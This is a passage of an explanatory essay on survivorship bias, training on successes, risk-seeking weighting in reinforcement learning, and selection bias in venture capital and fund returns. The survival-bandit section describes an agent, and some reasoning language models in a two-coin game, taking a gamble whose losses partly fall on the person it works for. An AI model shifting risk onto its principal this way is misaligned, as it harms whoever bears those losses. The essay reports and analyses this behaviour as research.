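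In a simple example, an event happens in 60% of years. One trader knows this, while an optimist believes the figure is 80%. They are equally patient, value wealth by its logarithm and divide their investments according to their beliefs. The optimist's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by a third each time the event happens and halves each time it doesn't. It falls to 35% of its starting level after ten years with six events, and to about 0.5% after fifty years with thirty events.

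A record without failures could easily produce an optimist of this kind, who wouldn't last in these markets. A pessimist who put the chance at 40% wouldn't last either. But patience can make up for a wrong estimate, so with a β of 0.95, the optimist would outlast an accurate trader with a β of 0.85.

When markets are incomplete, wrong beliefs can be an advantage. Blume and Easley describe cases in which optimists push asset prices so high that rational investors spend more now, save less, and eventually vanish. They also discuss work by DeLong and colleagues showing that investors with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns by taking more risk. Blume and Easley point out that higher average returns don't settle who survives, because the strategy with the highest average return may not have the fastest long-run growth.

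In a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Other rules give a firm some chance of surviving indefinitely, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that didn't maximise profits. If they survived by holding back more money than was best for their owners, a learner that copied them would be too cautious.

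### Downside risk

Managers often believe they have to take risks to succeed, yet models of learning and selection tend to predict that risky strategies lose out in the long run. Jaspersen and Peter (2017), in *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, argue that managers mostly accept risks with little downside, meaning little danger of a very bad result. In their simulation of a population of agents, learning from experience led to a weak preference for downside risk in the long run, while competitive selection led to a strong aversion to it. Selection favoured strategies with little downside risk even when their total risk was considerably higher.

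Two projects that both average 10 show how this can happen. One is the skewed gamble from earlier, which pays 12 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 8. The other is a long shot that pays 8 nineteen times in twenty and 48 once in twenty. The long shot has the larger standard deviation, 8.7 against 6, but it never loses money. If any loss closes a firm, only 35% of firms with the skewed gamble last ten years, compared with all of those with the long shot.

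A learner that tries both projects and compares them with a sure 10 will probably make the opposite choice. The skewed gamble will usually pay 12, so the learner will continue with it, while the long shot will usually pay 8, so the learner will stop. Selection for survival can leave plenty of variance in the record as long as most of it is on the upside, so "risky strategies die out" is too broad a conclusion.

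### Agents that must stop when they run out of money

An agent that can foresee its own bankruptcy may change its behaviour in advance. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this with a survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Each payoff raises or lowers the agent's budget, and the agent must stop if the budget reaches zero. It tries to maximise its total payoff over a fixed number of rounds. The agent knows all the probabilities, so missing data about failures cannot mislead it.

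An agent can't lose more than its budget, so gambling is attractive when it has little to lose, but bankruptcy also forfeits all later rounds, which discourages gambling when many remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that an agent with a large enough budget picks the option with the best average payoff. An agent with a small budget tends to play safe when many rounds are left. When few are left, it may pick the option with the most upside, however bad the downside.

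One example is a game with two coins and a starting budget of $1. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. With ten rounds to play, choosing silver every time gives a certain $11. Choosing gold first gives an even chance of going broke or reaching $11. Choosing silver in the nine rounds after a win brings the total to $20, so the average is $10. In a three-round game, choosing gold first is better, with an average of $6.88 against $6.50 for choosing silver first.

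Five language models available in early 2025 also played the game, as an illustration rather than a statistical test. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when the prompt allowed them as much computation as they needed, but silver when instructed to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver.

The agent's interests can conflict with those of the person it works for. The gold coin's true average is zero, so someone who must pay the agent's debts after it goes broke would prefer silver. Raising the penalty for losses doesn't help, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for outcomes that only the safer option can produce. This can rule out a particular bad outcome if the agent has another option whose possible outcomes don't overlap with those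 of the risky one.

They also propose making the agent plan over more rounds, so that it loses more by going bankrupt. The agent needs more added rounds when the safer option only slightly improves its chance of survival. The theory assumes a single resource and an agent that plans perfectly. They warn that changing rewards in practice could have side effects.

This agent gambles in the three-round game because someone else bears part of the loss. Its estimate of how often the gold coin loses is already accurate, so showing it more examples of failure would not make it choose silver.

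### The assumptions that decide the direction

In Denrell's 2003 model, risk looks attractive because the learner observes other firms but sees only the survivors. The learner in the hot stove models observes only its own results and can stop trying an option. If it stops after bad early results, it misses the later ones that would have corrected its impression. It therefore usually underrates variable options, unless their losses are so rare that it doesn't encounter them.

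Under repeated selection, firms face the risk of ruin again and again, which steadily reduces the number of bold firms. A learner that copies what most survivors do therefore becomes cautious, but one that averages the survivors' results still overrates boldness, as in the one-round model. In the market models, investors stake their own wealth and trade against people with more accurate beliefs. An investor who has learned from a record without failures may take too much risk and lose money to these people, but that loss doesn't stop new investors from learning the same lesson from the same record.

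## What training on successes optimises

In the earlier models, failures went missing because firms closed or learners gave up. Developers of machine-learning systems often remove failures on purpose, by training a system to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. This is called success conditioning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, mentions language models trained on highly rated answers, reasoning models trained on their own worked solutions that reached the right answer, and robots trained on practice runs that an automatic detector marked as successful.

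Russo proved that a system trained only on successful attempts need not become reckless. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, and the system imitates the successes exactly, its success rate can't fall.

### How the new policy follows from the old one

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, 200 by a shortcut and 800 by the main road. The shortcut works 40% of the time and the main road 90%, which gives 80 successful trips by the shortcut and 720 by the main road. A robot that imitates these 800 successes will take the shortcut 10% of the time, down from 20%.

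The 200 failed trips are not in the robot's training data, but they still affect what it learns, because each failure on the shortcut leaves one fewer shortcut trip to copy. A value estimator would learn nothing useful from the 800 successful trips, because both routes have a 100% success rate in that data.

Bayes' rule turns this counting into a formula. Write π₀(a|s) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation s. Write Q(s,a) for the chance that the attempt succeeds if the agent takes that action and then follows the old policy, and V(s) for the overall chance of success from that situation. The agent takes the action and goes on to succeed with probability π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a). Dividing by the overall chance of success gives the action's share of the successes, which is its probability under the new policy:

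π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

For the shortcut, this is 0.2 × 0.4/0.8, or 10%. An action becomes more likely if it succeeds more often than the old policy does on average, and less likely if it succeeds less often.

The same formula gives the frequency imitator's choices in the threshold table for firms, with the pass rate as the chance of success.

Russo uses a bandit problem with two arms (options) to show how weak the effect can be. One arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The old policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. The better arm accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so the new policy picks it 50.5% of the time, and the success rate rises to 50.005%. Always picking the better arm would raise it to 50.5%, so one round of success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap.

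### Why the success rate cannot fall

The new success rate for a single choice is the sum of each action's new probability times its success rate. Substituting the formula gives the average of Q² divided by V. Since the average of Q² equals V² plus the variance of Q, the new success rate is

V + Var(Q)/V = V × (1 + I), where I = Var(Q)/V²

Russo calls I the action-influence. It measures how much the success rate varies across the actions the old policy takes, relative to the average success rate. A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. For the delivery robot, I is 0.0625 and the success rate rises from 80% to 85%. For the two-armed bandit, I is only 0.0001.

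Most tasks involve a series of choices. Russo shows that the new policy's actions are at least as good on average as the old policy's in every situation, even if the agent went back to the old policy straight afterwards. Since its later choices are at least as good too, the chance of success from each situation rises by at least the fraction I(s):

(V₊(s) − V₀(s)) / V₀(s) ≥ I(s) ≥ 0

Russo's main theorem identifies the problem that success conditioning solves. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the best new policy within a "trust region", a limit on how far it may move from the old one. They need this limit because they estimate the gain from situations the old policy visited, and a very different policy may end up in other situations. The success-conditioned policy is an exact solution to this problem:

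maximise L(π), subject to Σ d⁺(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) I(s)

Here L(π) is the estimated gain in the success rate, and d⁺(s) is the average number of times a successful attempt passes through situation s. The distance χ²(s) is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in each action's probability divided by its old probability. Developers usually choose the limit in other trust-region methods, but in success conditioning the data determine it through the action-influence.

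Russo also proved that in every situation, the distance the policy moves equals both the action-influence and the relative gain from that one choice. A developer can therefore estimate how much the training helped by comparing the old and new policies, without running new trials.

### Why the usual failure is too little change

If all the actions succeed about equally often, success conditioning barely changes the policy, as with the two-armed bandit. It also slowly increases the probability of good actions that the old policy rarely took, because a single round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If the old policy succeeds half the time, an action that always works but was chosen 1% of the time rises only to 2%. The change can be much larger when success is rare. If the old policy succeeded only 2% of the time, the same action would rise from 1% to 50%. An action that the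 old policy never took stays at zero, however good it is.

Developers can repeat the process by collecting new attempts with the new policy. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so it takes 230 rounds to reach 99%. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly general conditions, repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. They found that this can take far more rounds than standard methods, but argued that slower progress can help because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

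Repeated success conditioning is also close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo shows that the first small training step on the successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. A developer who collects new attempts after every small step is in effect using REINFORCE to raise the success rate.

These results contradict the claim that learning from successes always makes a system take more risk. When an attempt can only succeed or fail, a risky action is one that fails more often, so training on successes makes it less likely. Two actions with the same success rate also have the same variance, so filtering for success can't favour one for being more variable. Risk-taking looked attractive in Denrell's model because the bold firms that survived had earned more than the cautious ones, whereas here every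 success counts the same.

### What exact imitation requires

The guarantee applies to a system that imitates the successes perfectly. This can be difficult because successful attempts contain lucky events that the system can't reproduce. Suppose the delivery robot slips on ice on 10% of its trips whatever it does, and succeeds on 10% of the trips with a slip and 90% of the others. Slips then occur in only 1.2% of its successful trips. The robot will still slip on 10% of future trips, 8.2 times as often as in its training data, which contains few examples of how to recover.

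Russo gives a bound on the harm from imperfect imitation. The success rate differs from that of a perfect imitator by at most

√(M × Δ/2)

where Δ measures how much worse the system predicts the actions in successful attempts than a perfect imitator would. M is the largest ratio between how often a perfect imitator meets a situation and how often that situation occurs in the successful attempts. With a Δ of 0.0002, the success rate could be off by 1 percentage point if M is 1, and by 2.9 points if M is 8.2. When a language model writes text, M is 1, because the text so far depends only on the words the model has chosen.

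A system may also be too simple to represent what the successful attempts did. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the example of a policy that can only cluster its actions around one value. If actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards and action 0 a low one, fitting this policy to the well-rewarded actions centres it on 0, the worst choice. Similarly, a car trained on drivers who passed an obstacle on the left or the right might steer straight into it.

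How developers define success matters too. Some methods label each attempt with whatever outcome it reached, then imitate it as an example of how to reach that outcome. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that existing versions of these methods don't necessarily improve the policy, although a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

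### When success means passing a threshold

Sorting attempts into successes and failures can hide the fact that some failures are much worse than others. Suppose the robot delivers its parcels on 95% of trips by a third route, but half the failures on that route injure someone, while failures on the main road only make a parcel late. Success conditioning will shift the robot towards the third route. The robot's success rate will rise, as the theorem guarantees, but the number of injuries may rise too.

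When developers score attempts on a scale, such as 0 to 1, and train a system only on those above a threshold, the system becomes more likely to pass the threshold. Its average score may not improve.

Russo illustrates this with a 100-armed bandit whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and follow beta distributions. One arm has steady rewards, which follow a Beta(18,2) distribution and are usually close to their average of 0.9. The other 99 arms are volatile, with rewards that average 0.5 but are mostly close to 0 or 1, as in a Beta(0.5,0.5) distribution.

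With one arm of each kind, a policy that picks each arm half the time has an average reward of 0.70. The table shows that policy after one round of success conditioning.

| Attempts kept | Steady arm passes | Volatile arm passes | New share of steady arm | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | over 99.9% | 50% | 67% | 0.77 |
| Above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Above 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 50% | 0.70 |
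| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 19% | 0.58 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the steady arm nearly always passes and the volatile arm usually doesn't. At 0.99, the volatile arm passes about four times as often as the steady arm, although its average reward is much lower. Repeating the process at 0.99 makes this worse, and after three rounds the policy picks the steady arm only about 1% of the time.

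With one steady arm and 99 volatile ones, the steady arm starts with a share of only 1%, so the average changes less. If all the volatile arms follow Beta(0.5,0.5), the average rises from 0.504 to 0.512 at a threshold of 0.8 and falls to 0.501 at 0.99.

As with firms, a high threshold favours variance, but the steady arm's average is so much higher here that the volatile arm passes more often only once the threshold reaches about 0.97. Thresholds therefore don't always encourage gambling, and a moderately high one can help a system learn a good policy faster. Return conditioning on a very high reward can also favour risky actions, as Paster and colleagues showed in a gambling experiment.

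### A faithful way to label graded rewards

Russo's remedy is to label each attempt a success at random, with probability equal to its reward, so an attempt that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of the label. Each action's success rate then equals its average reward, so the guarantee applies to average reward. In the two-arm example, 90% of the steady arm's attempts and 50% of the volatile arm's count as successes. The steady arm's share rises to 64% and the average reward to 0.76.

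This is less than the threshold of 0.8 achieved. Russo gives a formula for the difference, which compares the immediate gain in true reward from any other definition of success with the gain from faithful labels:

gain with other labels / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation

Here Ĩ is the action-influence under the other labels. The correlation is between how good each action really is and how good the other labels make it look. With two arms, it must be 1 or −1. At a threshold of 0.8, the square root is 1.8 and the correlation is 1, so the gain is 1.8 times as large as with faithful labels. At 0.99, the square root is 2.1 but the correlation is −1, so the average reward falls by about twice as much as faithful labels would have raised it.

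The policy also moves further from the old one at 0.99 than at 0.8. Here, a large change in the policy is evidence of a large improvement in the chance of passing, but not in the average reward.

Faithful labels also remove the bias from the example with 1,000 firms. If a loss of 10 scores 0 and a gain of 30 scores 1, the 500 cautious firms, which earned 10 each, score 0.5. About 250 of them therefore count as successes, along with the 250 bold firms that earned 30. A frequency imitator trained on these successes chooses boldness half the time, as the original firms did.

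The missing bold firms don't bias the imitator here because they all had the worst possible result, so they would never have counted as successes. If some had lost only 5, a few of those would have counted as successes, and leaving them out would bias the imitator against boldness.

Faithful labels can make learning very slow if the range of possible rewards is wide. Suppose two equally common actions have average rewards of 10 and 20. On a scale from 0 to 30, their success rates are 33% and 67%, and the action-influence is 0.11. If the scale has to start at −1,000 to allow for a rare disaster, the success rates are 98% and 99%, and the action-influence is about 0.00002.

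Developers can also weight each attempt by its reward instead of using random labels. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) shows that this weighting multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, so on average it has the same effect as faithful labels. Brun and Sun's convergence result also covers graded rewards, as long as the method weights actions by their true average rewards.

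### Exponential weighting

Some methods keep every attempt but make the best ones count much more, by weighting each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its reward and β is a positive number that the developer or the algorithm chooses. With a β of 0.1, an attempt that earns 20 counts 2.7 times as much as one that earns 10, and an attempt that earns 50 counts 55 times as much as one that earns 10.

An action's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times the average of e^(βR) over its results. If the results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is e^(βμ + β²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the value the method in effect assigns to the action:

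value = μ + βσ²/2

The method therefore adds β/2 times the variance to the mean. The sixteen-project and single-project firms both average 10, but their standard deviations are 5 and 20. With a β of 0.1, the cautious sixteen-project strategy scores 11.25 and the bold single-project strategy scores 30. If the two start out equally common, the bold share rises to 87%. Even if the bold strategy's true average were −8.75, the two would score the same. With a β of 0.01, the bold share rises only to 50.5%.

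This calculation includes every failure, and the method still favours options with more variable outcomes. Adding more data on failures wouldn't change that.

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is also a good approximation for other distributions when β is close to zero, and that a negative β penalises variance. But some methods, such as relative entropy policy search, can't use a negative β. This method for training robots chooses the strength of its exponential weights automatically but always keeps it positive, and *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) calls it "risk-seeking by construction". The paper also finds a possible benefit of risk-seeking updates, which can make an agent explore more widely, while risk-averse updates may make it settle too early on a poor policy.

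Methods with the same name can use different weights. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes reward-weighted regression as using exponential weights, which favour variance. The 2021 convergence proof covers a version that uses the rewards themselves as weights, and these don't favour variance.

### Control as inference

Exponential weights also appear in control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a probability problem. It assumes that each step of an attempt is "optimal" with probability e^r, where r is the reward for that step. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them achieves that.) It then calculates how probable each action is, given that every step was optimal.

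Levine explains why this leads to risk-seeking when outcomes depend on chance. Ordinarily, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to. With exact inference, it is worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[e^V(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation and E is the average over the possibilities. The best possibilities dominate this average, even if others are likely and extremely bad.

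Suppose an agent can accept a guaranteed reward of −1 or take a gamble that gives 0 or −10 with equal chance. The gamble averages −5, but its value under exact inference is the logarithm of (1 + e^−10)/2, or −0.69, so the agent takes it. The size of the loss hardly affects this value, which would still be −0.69 if the agent stood to lose 1,000 instead of 10.

This happens because the calculation takes success as given and infers both the agent's actions and its luck from it. Given that the gamble turned out to be optimal, the chance that it paid 0 is over 99.99%. The agent in effect assumes it has some control over the coin. Levine solves this by holding the true probabilities of events fixed and letting the inference change only the policy. The gamble is then worth its true average of −5, and the agent prefers the certain −1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls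 the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

Exponential weighting can also lead an agent to favour options it knows little about. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, tested a version of control as inference on bandits whose arms have hidden average rewards that drift over time. The exponential version gave each arm a bonus proportional to the agent's uncertainty about its hidden value. Noise in individual rewards did not add to the bonus, because its effect cancelled out of the calculation. In a test with four arms, this agent earned 164 fewer points of reward than it would have by always choosing the best arm. The shortfall was 59 points for an agent that never explored and 39 for Piray's method, which replaces the exponential with a function that levels off.

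### When only the best result matters

Favouring variance is sensible when only the best of many attempts counts. An engineer who wants a faster program can try hundreds of versions, keep the fastest and discard the rest with little loss. For this reason, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses exponential weighting to train a model while it searches for a solution to a particular problem. The method adjusts β for each starting point, and a larger β brings the objective closer to the maximum reward.

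Russo's arms show why this can work. In twenty attempts, the volatile arm has a 73% chance of scoring above 0.99 at least once, compared with 26% for the steady arm. The steady arm is still far better if every result matters, not just the best one.

### Averaging before weighting

Methods that estimate each action's average reward and then exponentiate it don't favour variance. The single-project and sixteen-project firms both average 10, so both strategies get a weight of e^(10β) and keep their original shares. Methods that exponentiate each result before averaging let a few very good results outweigh many bad ones.

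*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) analyses a broad class of such methods, which weight each action according to its advantage, meaning how much higher its expected return is than the old policy's average. The paper proves that if the weights meet certain conditions, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's. After training, developers can also adjust how strongly the weights affect the policy.

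The protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. If an agent has tried an action only once in a situation, a flexible model may treat that single result as the average, so a lucky result makes the action look better than it is. Missing failures cause a similar error on a larger scale. In the record of firms that at least broke even, the cautious survivors average 10.3 and the bold ones 20.2. With a β of 0.1, weighting by these averages raises the bold share from 41% of the record to 66%, although the two strategies are equally good.

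## How large the bias is in records of firms and funds

Researchers have measured survivorship bias in some markets by tracing the firms and funds missing from the records or estimating what happened to them. They found that the bias can make average returns on start-ups look many times too high, but adds only about one percentage point a year to the average return on mutual funds.

### Venture capital

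Venture capitalists buy shares in young private companies. These shares have no daily price, so an outsider can calculate a return only when a company goes public, finds a buyer or raises more money at a new valuation. All three are more likely when the company has done well.

Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, studied 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. About 21% of the rounds led to a stock market flotation, 20% to an acquisition and 9% to failure. In the other half, the company was still private when the data ended. Cochrane could calculate a return from the financing round to flotation or acquisition for only 22% of rounds. Most of the missing cases were therefore companies that were still private or acquisitions without a usable price, rather than known failures.

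Cochrane illustrates how to correct for this bias with an example. If every company went public as soon as its value had grown tenfold, every recorded return would be the same, and the returns would show only the threshold. But the share of companies that reach it at each age would still contain information about the rest.

The timing of exits can distinguish slow but highly variable growth from faster, less variable growth. Suppose 10% of companies are worth at least ten times their starting value after one year. This would happen if the logarithm of value grew by an average of 0.15 a year with a standard deviation of 1.68, or by an average of 1 a year with a standard deviation of 1.02. After four years, however, 31% of companies would be above the tenfold threshold in the first case and 80% in the second, because the mean grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation only with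 its square root.

Real companies have no single threshold, so Cochrane's full method models the whole process:

1. Each investment starts at $1, and its value changes at random every quarter. The logarithm of the change follows a normal distribution, with a mean that depends on interest rates and the stock market.
2. At each possible value V, a company has a chance 1/(1 + e^(−a(ln V − b))) of going public or finding a buyer that quarter. This chance rises smoothly with V. Companies that exit leave the calculation.
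3. Some of the remaining companies fail. Failure is most likely at the lowest values and impossible above a cut-off, k.
4. Companies that are still private go on to the next quarter, and the process repeats until the data end.
5. For any choice of parameters, these steps give the probability of every fate and return at every age. A computer searches for the parameters that make the actual record most probable, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood.

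In the fitted model, a company still worth what investors first paid has a 2% chance of an exit each quarter. The chance rises to 18% at ten times that value and to 50% at about 45 times. Companies start to fail when they have lost three-quarters of their value.

The correction greatly changes the estimates. A log return is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an investment grows, so a log return of 15% means growth of about 16%.

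| Measure | Recorded exits only, total return | All investments after correction, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log return | 108% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of log return | 135% | 89% |
| Mean arithmetic return | 698% | 59% |
| Standard deviation of arithmetic return | 3,282% | 107% |

Cochrane compares the two columns directly, which exaggerates the effect of the correction, because the first column gives returns over the whole time from investment to exit and the second gives annual returns. Even if every exit had taken five years, though, a log return of 108% would be 22% a year, still well above 15%.

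The corrected arithmetic mean is high because returns vary widely. In an average quarter, the log return has a mean of 3.75% and a standard deviation of 44.5%. The mean arithmetic return is therefore e^(0.0375 + 0.445²/2) − 1, or 14.6%, and four quarters add up to 59%. Without the variance term, the total would be about 15%. As in the earlier example of compounding, a few huge successes raise the average far above the typical result.

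### How far to trust the correction

The method relies on assumptions that the data can't fully test. The most important is that a company's chance of an exit depends on how much its value has grown, not on how long that took. Cochrane calls this "surely unrealistic" over very short and very long periods. In an earlier working paper, Cochrane modelled failure more simply and estimated a corrected mean log return of about 7%, half the later figure. The arithmetic mean in that paper, 53%, was similar to the later one.

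Other checks support the general result. Cochrane got qualitatively similar estimates when he excluded data from after 1997, and also when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless. Cochrane also cites a study by Chen and colleagues of 148 venture funds that had already closed and paid out, so their final returns were known. The funds averaged a compound return of 13.4% a year and an arithmetic return of 45%.

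Leaving out bad results can also hide risk, because the results that remain are less spread out. In the tenfold example, the recorded returns don't vary at all. In 2010, Korteweg and Sorensen developed a more general correction for venture capital and found higher risk after applying it. A learner that penalizes variance would therefore overestimate the return and underestimate the risk if it learned only from the successes.

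Later estimates vary, but average returns remain high after correction. *TechRank* (2022), a paper on valuing technology companies, describes a 2009 study by Ewens that measured returns from one financing round to the next. Ewens estimated an alpha of 27%, meaning a return 27 percentage points above what the investments' exposure to the stock market would explain. Yet 60% of the investments had a negative log return, meaning they lost money.

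The most recent re-estimate is by Maréchal, Burguet and Mermoud, in *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023). They used nearly 120,000 observations from 2010 to 2022, six times as many as Cochrane, and filled in missing valuations with machine learning. After correcting for selection, they estimated an expected return of about 38% a year and an alpha of 32%, the same as Cochrane's. They report a median error of less than 4% in the inferred log values, but they could measure this error only for companies with a known value, and companies that never reported one may be different.

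High returns on start-ups don't necessarily reach the people who invest in venture funds. In *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital*, Korteweg and Nagel (2016) found large positive abnormal returns on investments in start-ups but abnormal returns close to zero for the funds. Funds charge fees, which Cochrane puts at 2–3% a year plus 20–30% of profits.

Much of the difference between venture investors' results may also be luck. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared real portfolios with random ones matched on size, timing, location and mix of sectors. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain a company that returned many times the investment. A few such companies can determine a whole portfolio's return. When Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan removed the best 5% of ventures from a portfolio that returned 22% a year, its risk-adjusted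 return became negative. Someone who copies the investors with the best records may therefore mostly be copying those who happened to own one of these companies.

### Mutual funds

Mutual funds publish their returns while they operate, so researchers can use old records to add back the funds that closed. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged with another, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return. Tracking funds this way requires a list made before any of them failed, but no model of how selection works.

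Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, lists several early estimates of how much the bias adds to average annual returns. Brown and Goetzmann put it at 0.8 percentage points, Malkiel at 1.4, and Elton and colleagues at between zero and two. The estimates differ partly because the bias depends on the length of the record. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in a paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 American funds that invested in shares between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 disappeared. The bias was 0.07 points a year in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples and about 1 in samples longer than 15 years.

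The bias grows with the length of the record because funds tend to close after several poor years, not just one. Suppose a fund closes when its total return over two years is too low. A return from the middle of the record then counts towards two tests, one with the year before and one with the year after, while the final year's return has counted towards only one. Longer records contain a larger share of returns that have passed two tests, so their average is more inflated. If funds closed after a single bad year, the length of the record wouldn't affect the bias.

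The bias should also be larger for riskier funds. In one calculation, Carhart and colleagues assume that returns average zero with a standard deviation of 5%, and that a fund closes after any year with a return below −9.06%. About 3.5% of funds then close each year, and the survivors' average is 0.4 points too high. With a standard deviation of 10% and the same cut-off, 18% of funds close each year, and the formula for the survivors' average gives a bias of 3.2 points, eight times as large.

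Evidence from real funds also supports this, but less directly. Each year, 4.5% of aggressive growth funds closed, compared with 2.9% of long-term growth funds. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens, 2010) reports a stronger link between survival and performance among small funds.

The bias appears to be about as large in more recent data as in the older studies. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, an analysis by the fund company Dimensional, uses data from 1991 onwards on 4,102 funds, of which 2,545 didn't survive. The average alpha was −0.05% a month among survivors and −0.15% among all funds, a difference of about 1.2 percentage points a year.

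### Distorted lessons about what works

Carhart and colleagues compared all funds with those that survived for at least five more years. They found that leaving out failed funds also changes which features of a fund seem to improve its performance. The bias may therefore change which fund someone chooses, while an error of one point a year might not if it affected every fund equally.

Funds that traded more did no better or worse than others when all funds were included, but among survivors, a fund that traded twice as much as average appeared to earn about 0.4 percentage points more a year. High fees also looked less harmful among survivors. In an analysis that allowed for several features at once, each extra percentage point in fees reduced the annual return by 1.15 points among all funds but by only 0.44 among survivors. A likely reason is that expensive funds were more likely to close,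 so those that stayed open had needed better results to survive.

Carhart and colleagues had the full data, so they could test Heckman's two-step correction, a common statistical remedy. The first step estimates each fund's chance of survival from features such as size, fees and past returns. The second step adds a term to the analysis of returns to account for the luck a fund with that chance would have needed to survive. If luck is normally distributed, this term is the λ in the earlier formula for the survivors' average.

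The correction worked only partly. In the analysis with several features, it moved the estimated cost of a point in fees from 0.44 to 0.71, closer to the true 1.15. When fees were the only feature, it moved the estimate from 0.85 to 0.72, further from the true 1.14. Carhart and colleagues attribute the worse estimate to the omission of past performance, which affects both survival and later returns. Someone with data only on survivors could not have checked the corrected estimates against the complete record.

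Leaving out closed funds also made skill harder to detect. Among all funds, the 10% with the best returns in one year beat the worst 10% by 0.63% a month the next year, but the gap was 0.52% a month among funds that survived to the end of the data. Funds that do badly twice in a row tend to close, which removes some of the clearest evidence that poor performance lasts. Differences in volatility can have the opposite effect, making performance seem to persist when it doesn't.

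Adding closed funds back to the data can cause the opposite error, much like the hot stove effect. A fund that closes after bad luck has no chance to recover, so weighting every fund's average equally, however short its life, will understate how good the funds were.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds report to commercial databases voluntarily, so a fund can choose when to join and can stop reporting without closing. Many add their earlier returns when they join, usually only if those returns were good. Euromoney's *FM round-up* gives Ibbotson Associates' figures for Tass, a large database, from 1995 to March 2004. The average compound return was 16.64% a year with these added returns and 14.74% without them.

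At least one estimate of the bias from funds that stop reporting is smaller. CXO Advisory, summarizing research on such funds, puts it at about 0.5% a year in hedge fund indexes. The bias was highest in years when many funds disappeared, including 1998 and 2008, and came mainly from small funds.

Successful funds can be missing from the databases too. Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025), in *What Do We Know About Institutional-Quality Hedge Funds?*, listed 649 managers with at least $1 billion each in hedge fund assets and found that 178 of them were not in the commercial databases. According to an article by Alpha Architect, a 2023 study by Barth and colleagues combined six such databases with confidential regulatory filings and found that the industry had performed better than studies based on the databases alone had suggested. Some successful funds may not report their results because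 they already have all the investors they want and would gain little from reporting. A learner that assumed every missing fund had failed would therefore be too pessimistic.

### Risk attitudes among entrepreneurs

In *How endogenous risk preferences and sample selection affect analysis of firm survival*, Cho and Orazem (2020) found that entrepreneurs' willingness to take risks looked better once missing failures were restored. They used two long-running American surveys that follow the same people. Their result runs against Denrell's 2003 argument that risk looks attractive because failures are missing, which implies that restoring them should make it look worse.

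Many studies measure attitudes to risk only among current entrepreneurs, which leaves out people whose firms have already closed. These entrepreneurs also answer after learning how their business is doing, and success may change their attitude. When Cho and Orazem measured attitudes this way, people more willing to take risks seemed no less likely to close their firms, and sometimes more likely. After removing both problems, Cho and Orazem found that firm closures fell steadily as willingness to take risks rose.

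Selection alone could hide such a pattern. Suppose 100 cautious founders start 50 fragile firms and 50 sturdy ones, while 100 risk-tolerant founders start 20 fragile firms and 80 sturdy ones. All the fragile firms close before a survey, and a tenth of the sturdy ones close after it. The closure rate among surveyed firms is then 10% in both groups. Counting every firm, 55 of the cautious founders' firms closed, compared with 28 of the risk-tolerant founders' firms.

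*Risk Aversion or Risk Management?* (Cho and Orazem, 2011), an earlier version of the work, suggests that measured attitudes to risk partly reflect ability, because the people least averse to risk may be those best at judging and managing it. Cho and Orazem's result therefore doesn't mean that gambling keeps firms alive. It also differs from a prediction in psychology, described in *The Impact of Risk Attitudes on Entrepreneurial Survival* (Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos, 2008), that entrepreneurs with moderate attitudes to risk survive longest.

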